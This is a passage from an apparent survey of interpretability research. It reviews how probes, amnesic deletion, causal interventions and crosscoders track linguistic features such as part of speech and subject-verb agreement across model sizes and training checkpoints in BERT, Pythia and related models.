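As model size increases, the best layer improves slightly on familiar collections, but the average over all layers gets worse on an unseen collection. The 8B model's 0.352 on the unseen collection is barely above the 0.336 of a baseline that uses only essay length, sentence length and word length. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes mostly learned features of each collection, such as its topics and language. In that case, a larger model may just give the probe more irrelevant detail to learn from.

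### Wider vectors make stronger probes

Larger models usually have wider vectors, so a linear probe on them has more weights. The part-of-speech probe has 128 × 51 = 6,528 weights for each layer's vector in Pythia 14M and 1,024 × 51 = 52,224 in Pythia 410M. A higher score on the larger model could therefore come partly from the probe's extra weights.

A wider model can let a probe memorise many more labels. A linear classifier can usually divide up to about $2d$ randomly placed points in $d$ dimensions into any two groups, which is roughly 256 points at a width of 128 and 2,048 at a width of 1,024. In an untrained model, where every word has a random vector, a probe on the wider model could therefore memorise the labels of about eight times as many words.

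Extra weights in a probe can also lower its score. In the proficiency study, the 8B model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and the probes were trained on about 4,800 essays. A linear regression with almost as many weights as examples can easily fit noise. The linear regression probe did unusually badly on the 8B model, averaging 0.531 across layers, compared with 0.630 on the 4B model. Without that probe, the two models are practically tied on familiar collections.

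Researchers can check whether stronger probes explain a trend across model sizes by training probes on meaningless labels at every size. Li and Kim did this with shuffled labels, so their trend is unlikely to come from stronger probes. Waldis and colleagues used control tasks only on models with 10M to 200M parameters, to save computation, so their results for larger models lack this check. The codelength ratio partly controls for probe strength because its baseline has the same width as the trained model.

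### Whether different sizes share an encoding

Directions from models of different widths lie in different spaces, so the angle between them can't be measured. Angles measured within each model are also hard to compare across sizes, because chance angles depend on the width. A 45-degree turn of the part-of-speech subspace is close to the angle expected by chance in Pythia 14M but far from it in Pythia 410M.

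Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) avoid this problem in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* by reducing every model's vectors to the 100 directions in which they vary most. Their texts switch between English and German every three sentences, and the property they study is the number of sentences since the last switch. The average vectors for 0, 1 and 2 sentences define a plane. The researchers locate this plane separately in each half of the data and measure the angle between the two planes.

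In Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters, the angles were 17, 22, 27, 20 and 20 degrees, compared with 84 to 86 degrees for shuffled labels. The encoding is thus reproducible at every size. The angles show no steady trend with size, although five models are too few to exclude a weak one. Angles also depend on the number of dimensions in the subspace, so comparing them can be difficult even when widths are equal. In a related test with up to 51 values instead of three, the angle for shuffled labels fell from 78 to 51 degrees as the subspaces gained dimensions.

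These angles show that each model has a consistent encoding, but the encoding could still differ between sizes. Testing a probe on a model of another size is a more direct check, and the little evidence available suggests that probes transfer poorly. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for whether an answer is correct reached an AUC of 0.68 on GPT-2 Medium when trained on that model and 0.59 when trained on the smaller GPT-2. A probe trained on GPT-2 Medium performed at chance on GPT-2. As with different seeds, poor transfer may only mean that the models use different coordinates for the same organisation.

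Some evidence suggests that the organisation of linguistic information also changes with model size. In a second experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes on one BLiMP dataset at a time and tested them on 40 datasets. Probes did better on the kind of error they had learned from, and this advantage was largest in small and mid-sized models. In larger models, a probe fitted on one kind of error was more likely to detect others. This suggests that small models represent different kinds of error along more separate directions than large models, which rely more on a common one. Rotating a small model's vectors to match a large model's could not remove this difference, because rotation preserves the angles between directions.

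## Whether the model uses the information, and whether the same parts go on using it

A probe can detect information that the model does not use. For example, later layers may still encode a word's grammatical class even though only an early layer uses it. The direct test is to remove the property from the representations and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

### Deleting a property from BERT

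Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a general test for linguistic properties. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it reads from every vector, and train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. To delete a single direction $w$ from a vector $h$, they compute

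$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and the probe adds the two coordinates, so that $w$ is (1, 1), the result is (−0.5, 0.5). The probe's sum falls from 7 to 0, and is 0 for every other word too.

Deleting directions can harm a model no matter what information they contain, so the researchers also delete the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows how often BERT's output layer still picks the right word after each kind of deletion from the last layer's 768-dimensional vectors.

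| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction, intact | Random directions deleted | Property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
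| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Part of speech clearly matters, since deleting the 12-tag version lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowers it by fewer than 5. BERT predicts words slightly better without information about where phrases start, even though a probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer. The dependency result is harder to interpret, because the procedure leaves only 30 of the 768 directions and the random control does nearly as much damage.

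In these experiments the word BERT has to predict is left in its input, so the task is mostly copying, and phrase structure helps little with that. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as is usual in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Deleting information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT therefore makes a little use of phrase boundaries here, though far less than the probe's accuracy might suggest.

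The masked version also shows which predictions depend most on part of speech. Without the 12-tag information, accuracy falls from 82% to 17% on determiners but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, a difference that a single score for part of speech would not show. In place of words such as "and", "of" and "a", the model predicts "rotate", "say" and "final".

Probes can also mislead about which layers use a property. In the masked setting, removing part-of-speech information does the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read it accurately only towards the top of the network. A stable centre of gravity, which describes where a probe finds a property, is therefore not evidence that the model keeps using the property in the same layers.

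Deletion can leave information behind, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. When the researchers deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so the network could rebuild most of the information from what remained. Deletion can also remove too much. To check, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for the 12-tag scheme but only to 74% for dependencies.

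Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for prediction. The lack of correlation means little, because they tested only six properties and the number of deleted directions varied widely between them. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a model does not always use information that can be decoded from it. These results all come from one fully trained BERT model. Running the same deletions on the MultiBERTs checkpoints would show whether BERT begins to rely on part of speech as soon as probes can detect it, or only later.

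### Syntax probes and grammatical choices in 32 models

If models use the syntax that probes find, we might expect models with better probe scores to make better grammatical choices. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 finished models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters: 21 that predict the next token, seven relatives of BERT, and four T5 models, which read a text with one network and write with another.

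Their main probe looks for the links between words in a sentence. In "She opened the can", "She" and "can" depend on "opened", and "the" depends on "can". The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes the distance

$$d(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

match the number of links between words $i$ and $j$, which is 1 for "the" and "can" and 2 for "She" and "can". The researchers then connect the words in the way that gives the smallest total distance, and count how many of the true links they recover. If the probe attaches "the" to "opened", it gets two links out of three.

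They also trained a variant that can only rotate the vectors and rescale each direction, and a probe that identifies the word that each word depends on. They tested grammatical choices with the usual minimal-pair test on BLiMP's 67,000 pairs.

Across the 32 models, each additional ten percentage points of syntactic links recovered was associated with only 1.3 points more accuracy on BLiMP, and the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The slope was zero for the probe that identifies which word each word depends on. On subject-verb agreement, where syntactic links should matter most, all three slopes were slightly negative.

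Of the 13 groups of phenomena, only the agreement of words such as "himself" with the noun they refer to showed a significant relation. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because a control probe, deliberately chosen to be non-syntactic, produced a similar one. The control probe predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context, and its score significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

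The data don't justify the researchers' strongest wording, that probing "does not at all" predict grammatical performance. For the main probe, the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30, so grammatical performance could still rise by up to three points for every ten-point rise in the probing score. The regressions also combine models that use the words on both sides of a position with models that use only earlier words, and the researchers had to calculate sentence scores differently for the two. Combining them could hide a relation that exists within one architecture.

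Agarwal and colleagues also compared only finished models. Within one training run, probe scores and minimal-pair accuracy can rise together, as they did in the RoBERTa checkpoints that Liu and colleagues studied. This doesn't contradict Agarwal and colleagues' finding, because many things improve at once early in training.

### Whether the two tests measure the same thing

One reply to this result is that the probes and the minimal pairs test for different information. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a perfect probe links "keys" to "are". But to choose "are" over "is", the model also needs the information that "keys" is plural, which the links do not record. Most of the other links in the sentence do not affect whether the verb is singular or plural.

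Agarwal and colleagues partly answered this by looking at single links in four difficult BLiMP datasets on agreement and on filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" belongs to a gap later in the sentence. For each sentence, they checked whether the probe found the link that should decide the choice and whether the model chose correctly. In three of the datasets, the probe was right and the model wrong, or the reverse, on about 40 to 60% of the pairs for most models.

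This figure exaggerates the independence of the two outcomes. If the probe finds the link in 40% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 90%, the outcomes must differ on at least half of the sentences, even if the model fails only where the probe fails. A fairer measure would compare the model's accuracy when the probe succeeds with its accuracy when the probe fails. The researchers did something close to this with whole sentences. Only 8 of the 67 datasets had five or more models with significantly better probe scores on the pairs the model got right.

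*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a syntax probe more often misses links between distant words and links deep inside a sentence, but that the predictability of the words doesn't affect its accuracy. Sentence probabilities depend directly on how predictable the words are, so there is no strong reason to expect the probe's errors to coincide with errors in judgments based on those probabilities.

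The annotation that a probe is trained to predict can also be too narrow. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In the annotation, the subject and verb of the embedded clause are one link apart in all three. But the distance the probe measured between them was shorter after "think" and longer after "expect" than after "see", in most layers of all 13 models tested. The differences were modest, roughly 5 to 20% of the usual distance. Chen and Chin explain them with a theory of clause structure that the annotation leaves out. Whether or not that theory is right, a score based on the annotation does not measure how well a model represents such distinctions.

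Another reply is that a different probe might do better. For instance, Li and Kim's probe for grammaticality itself overtook sentence probabilities in large models. But how well such probes do still depends on the phenomenon. In six models, Wang and colleagues' grammaticality probes scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on agreement but only 0.63 to 0.78 on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply.

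Even a perfect correlation would not settle whether the model uses what the probe reads, because better models could improve on both tests independently. Settling it requires intervening on the model's activations and measuring the effect on its output. Chen and Chin swapped in the vector of a different main verb and tested whether this affected later representations, but they left open whether the model's behaviour relies on the representation. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) scales the activations of several attention heads in Pythia 1B up or down and measures the effect on the model's BLiMP accuracy. The results suggest that these heads help the model handle sentence structure in general, not only the filler-gap sentences that were the study's main concern.

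### Learning agreement in 11 Pythia runs

Yao and colleagues intervened on Pythia 1B and all ten seeds of Pythia 410M throughout training. Their sentences have 16 possible subjects and begin with phrases like "The guard near the doctors". The model has to prefer "is", "was" and "has" after a singular subject and their plural forms after a plural one. They used 400 minimal pairs to find the relevant components and 192 others to test them.

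A pair counts as correct only if the model chooses the right verb form for both the singular and the plural subject. At steps 256 and 512, the models always prefer the singular verb, so they score close to 0% on pairs even though they get about half of the individual sentences right. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten 410M models is 96.9%, and Pythia 1B reaches 99.0%. By the end of training, these fall to 91.7% and 94.8%. The agreement gap, which measures how strongly the model prefers the right form, hardly changes over the same period (from 3.35 to 3.39 for the median 410M model). Judged only by its output, the model has finished learning this task after less than 2% of training.

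To see what happens inside, the researchers look for the neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward parts of the layers, that support agreement at the subject. They multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the agreement gap, which estimates how much the neuron contributes. Since this is only an estimate, they then test the highest-ranked neurons by intervention, using the measures of necessity and sufficiency introduced earlier. If $C_k$ is the set of the top $k$ neurons, the size of the circuit at the subject is

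$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \min(\text{necessity}(C_k),\ \text{sufficiency}(C_k)) \ge 50\%\}.$$

In other words, it is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that are at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. The table gives this count at three checkpoints, and the attention head that contributes most to carrying the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. "22/11" means head 11 in layer 22, counting from 0.

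| Run | Neurons, step 2,000 | Neurons, step 18,000 | Neurons, step 143,000 | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, seed 0 | 766 | 15 | 12 | 22/11 | 22/11 |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 22 | 6 | 19/15 | 19/15 |
| 410M, seed 2 | 345 | 29 | 48 | 23/10 | 21/9 |
| 410M, seed 3 (outlier) | 491 | 14 | 30 | 23/11 | 23/0 |
| 410M, seed 4 (outlier) | 446 | 160 | 255 | 17/8 | 22/6 |
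| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 178 | 29 | 20/15 | 20/15 |
| 410M, seed 6 | 569 | 15 | 8 | 21/6 | 22/4 |
| 410M, seed 7 | 473 | 17 | 14 | 17/3 | 17/3 |
| 410M, seed 8 | 467 | 14 | 14 | 22/7 | 16/13 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 24 | 58 | 23/1 | 16/14 |
| 1B | 555 | 21 | 31 | 15/7 | 13/7 |

Every run needs fewer neurons at the end than at step 2,000, usually by a factor of ten or more. Most of the reduction happens by step 18,000. After that the trend is mixed, and the number rises again in five runs, including the two outliers.

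Yao and colleagues score each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. In eight of the ten 410M runs, the leading head scores lower at the end than the leading head did at step 2,000. In seed 8, for example, the top score falls from 85% to 49%. So although agreement becomes concentrated in fewer neurons at the subject, in most of these runs it doesn't become concentrated in a single head.

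### Which parts stay and which parts change

In Pythia 1B, one head gradually gives way to another. The scores below show how the change happened.

| Head in Pythia 1B | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 7 | 49% | 51% | 43% | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| Layer 15, head 2 | 31% | 24% | 18% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Layer 13, head 7 | Under 4% | 12% | 22% | 41% | 55% | 67% |

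Switching off the main head from step 2,000 in the finished model would have almost no effect on agreement. The head that replaces it also changes during training. At step 8,000 it takes nearly all its information from the subject. By the end of training it takes about half as much from the preposition as from the subject, so the subject's grammatical number must have spread to later words by then.

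As Yao and colleagues report, no model has the same set of top three heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000, but individual heads often remain in the top three. In Pythia 1B, head 2 in layer 15 is in the top three at both steps. Four of the ten 410M runs also keep the same leading head, or four of eight if we exclude the two outliers.

The neurons are even more persistent. All 21 neurons that Pythia 1B needs at step 18,000 were among the 42 it needed at step 8,000, and 18 of them are still among the 31 it needs at the end of training. Across the 410M runs, the neurons common to the sets from all the later checkpoints make up a median of 85% of the run's smallest set. The only exceptions are the outlier runs, whose sets from before and after their loss spikes barely overlap.

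Training therefore does not replace the whole mechanism, but it does change where many of these neurons send their signal. To trace the signal, the researchers alter a neuron and measure the effect on the verb, then repeat the test while holding one attention head at its original value. The part of the effect that disappears must have passed through that head. Early in training, the most important neurons in Pythia 1B work mainly through head 7 in layer 15. Later they work through both that head and head 7 in layer 13, and finally mainly through the head in layer 13.

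By the end of training, the leading head is also at a similar depth across seeds, although the specific head differs from run to run. In the 410M models it is in layers 16 to 23 of 24, on average about 83% of the way up the network, and in Pythia 1B it is at 81%. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found a similar pattern for the depth of probes in BERT.

### The final circuit in Pythia 1B

For the fully trained Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues reduced the mechanism for subject-verb agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 act at the subject and are active for plural nouns but nearly inactive for singular nouns and non-nouns. Head 7 in layer 13 carries the signal to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Five of these eight work against agreement, and replacing their activations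 with averages strengthens the model's preference for the correct verb form by 25%.

The intact model has an agreement gap of 3.48 after the original sentence and −3.48 after its counterpart with the other number. Replacing the whole circuit with average activations leaves a gap of 0.76, and giving it the activations from the counterpart turns the gap into −2.29. This gives

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48-0.76}{3.48} = 78\%, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48+2.29}{3.48+3.48} = 83\%.$$

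For comparison, intervening on the same head and on all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, gives 83% and 88%. Within the head, a single direction out of 256 accounts for nearly all of the effect.

The circuit also works on sentences that were not used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia it is 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, and it transfers to 13 new subjects and 36 new verbs. It does much worse when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency falls to 42%. The neurons that adjust the verb may depend on a noun right before the verb.

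Yao and colleagues built this circuit partly by hand and do not consider it complete. They chose 21 candidate neurons, removed the three that mattered least, and left out the first layer because disabling it damages the model's predictions in general. They note that head 2 in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition carry some of the signal. They built no comparable circuit for an earlier checkpoint, so the evidence for change over training comes from neuron counts and head scores, not from comparing two circuits.

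### Tracking features with crosscoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers track features instead, which are directions that each stand for something more specific. Separate sparse autoencoders trained on each checkpoint would give lists of features that don't correspond to one another, so a crosscoder learns a single list for several checkpoints at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied this method to pretraining.

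The crosscoder takes the vector $x_c$ for the same token at each checkpoint $c$ and computes one shared set of feature activations $f$. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's vector from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^c_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising active features, so that only a few of the 16,384 features are active on any one token. Each checkpoint has its own matrix $W^c_{\text{dec}}$, so a feature can keep the same index while its direction changes between checkpoints. A rotation that breaks a frozen probe therefore does not necessarily count as losing a feature.

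To find the features that matter for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues estimate each feature's indirect effect. They start from the log probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one, and ask how much this difference would rise if the feature were zero. Suppose that a model gives the right verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, and that without the feature both would be 0.4. The difference rises from −1.10 to 0, so the indirect effect is 1.10. The relative indirect effect is a checkpoint's share of the total:

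$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

A feature with effects of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 at three checkpoints has shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The shares leave out the sign of each effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can have the same shares as one that always helps.

The study uses middle-layer vectors from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B. The researchers place the Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. At about 2 million tokens per step, these are steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Yao and colleagues compared the last two checkpoints of the same model. Pythia's accuracy on agreement passes 90% by step 2,000 and then stays level.

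The features that matter at step 512 include detectors for fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists" and for the word "woman". By step 2,000, the model has a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, with shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A feature for nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions", has most of its effect at the end of training (0.00, 0.18 and 0.82), and one for prepositions has almost all of its effect there (0.99). Many important features are shared between steps 2,000 and 143,000, but others have almost all their effect at only one of those steps, so, as with the neurons, part of the mechanism still changes after accuracy has levelled off.

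In OLMo, accuracy mostly levels off after 33 billion tokens, but more abstract features, such as one for plural nouns that name jobs, keep appearing until 3 trillion. In BLOOM, some early features work for only one language, including a detector for the main verb in English. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens, the languages came to share clearly more of their ten most important agreement features, though accuracy hardly changed. The overlap grew most among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi shares fewer features, and many of those it does share detect punctuation and brackets.

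A feature's share can change even if the representation does not. The share measures how much the feature affects the output, and this effect also depends on the later layers. If those layers begin to use a feature that was already present, its share rises. The decoder matrices separately measure how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint. Comparing the two measures for each important feature would help to distinguish new information from new uses of existing information.

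The descriptions of features are also less reliable than the numbers. The researchers wrote them after looking at the texts that activate each feature most, which they acknowledge is partly subjective. Early checkpoints yield more features that nobody can interpret, so some of the apparent progress from fragments to grammar may reflect which features people can describe. The researchers also estimated the features' effects with gradients instead of switching off each feature in turn.

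### A stable algorithm with changing parts

Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm stayed stable while the heads carrying it out changed, but they described the model more coarsely, using circuits made of whole attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. They tested the algorithm's stability on only one of their four tasks, in which the model reads a text such as "When Anna and Tom got home, Tom gave the keys to" and has to answer "Anna".

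The algorithm has three steps. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Others pass this information to a last group, which steers that group away from the repeated name. The last group then copies "Anna" to the output or lowers the probability of "Tom". For each step, the researchers measured the effect of disabling the heads responsible, as a share of the effect of disabling everything that could have contributed. In Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B, the shares were generally above 50% at every checkpoint tested, and above 70% for the last group, and they did not change sharply when one head took over from another. One head in the 160M model began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task.

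This is good evidence that a role can persist when the head filling it changes. It is weaker evidence that the model never changes its method, because the researchers worked out the algorithm from the finished model and began measuring only once all the types of head were present. Their test would have missed a different method used earlier. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more than one algorithm.

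For subject-verb agreement, the earlier study measured which components belong to the circuit and how many there are, but not whether the circuit's algorithm is stable. Yao and colleagues nevertheless describe the study as finding a stable algorithm across tasks that include agreement. On all four tasks, the sets of components tended to be steadier in larger models. The sets could still change considerably late in training in smaller models and in a task about choosing "he" or "she".

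Whether Pythia 1B keeps the same algorithm for agreement depends on how finely we describe it. At the level of "register the subject's number, carry it to the end, and choose the verb", the algorithm is the same at steps 2,000 and 143,000, but a more detailed description would differ. The early leading head is in the last layer, where Pythia runs attention and feed-forward parts side by side, so no neuron can process that head's output before the model makes its prediction. The later leading head is two layers lower, and eight neurons in the final circuit adjust the verb after it. The model seems to have added a processing stage to its main route as well as changing its leading head.

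Some causal measurements can't detect a change in which heads and neurons the model uses. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces the vector of the noun that comes between subject and verb, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", and measures the effect on agreement. The effect is +0.020 at step 256 and +0.022 at the end of training, and it stays small and positive at every checkpoint in between. This is the noun's overall effect, whichever heads and neurons are involved, so the result is compatible with the turnover in Pythia 1B.

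Researchers could adapt the three-step test to agreement by defining the roles of registering, carrying and reading out the subject's number, then measuring at each checkpoint how much of the agreement gap passes through the components that fill each role. Defining the roles from an early checkpoint as well as from the final one would show whether the early method is a rough version of the later one or a different method that gives the same answers.
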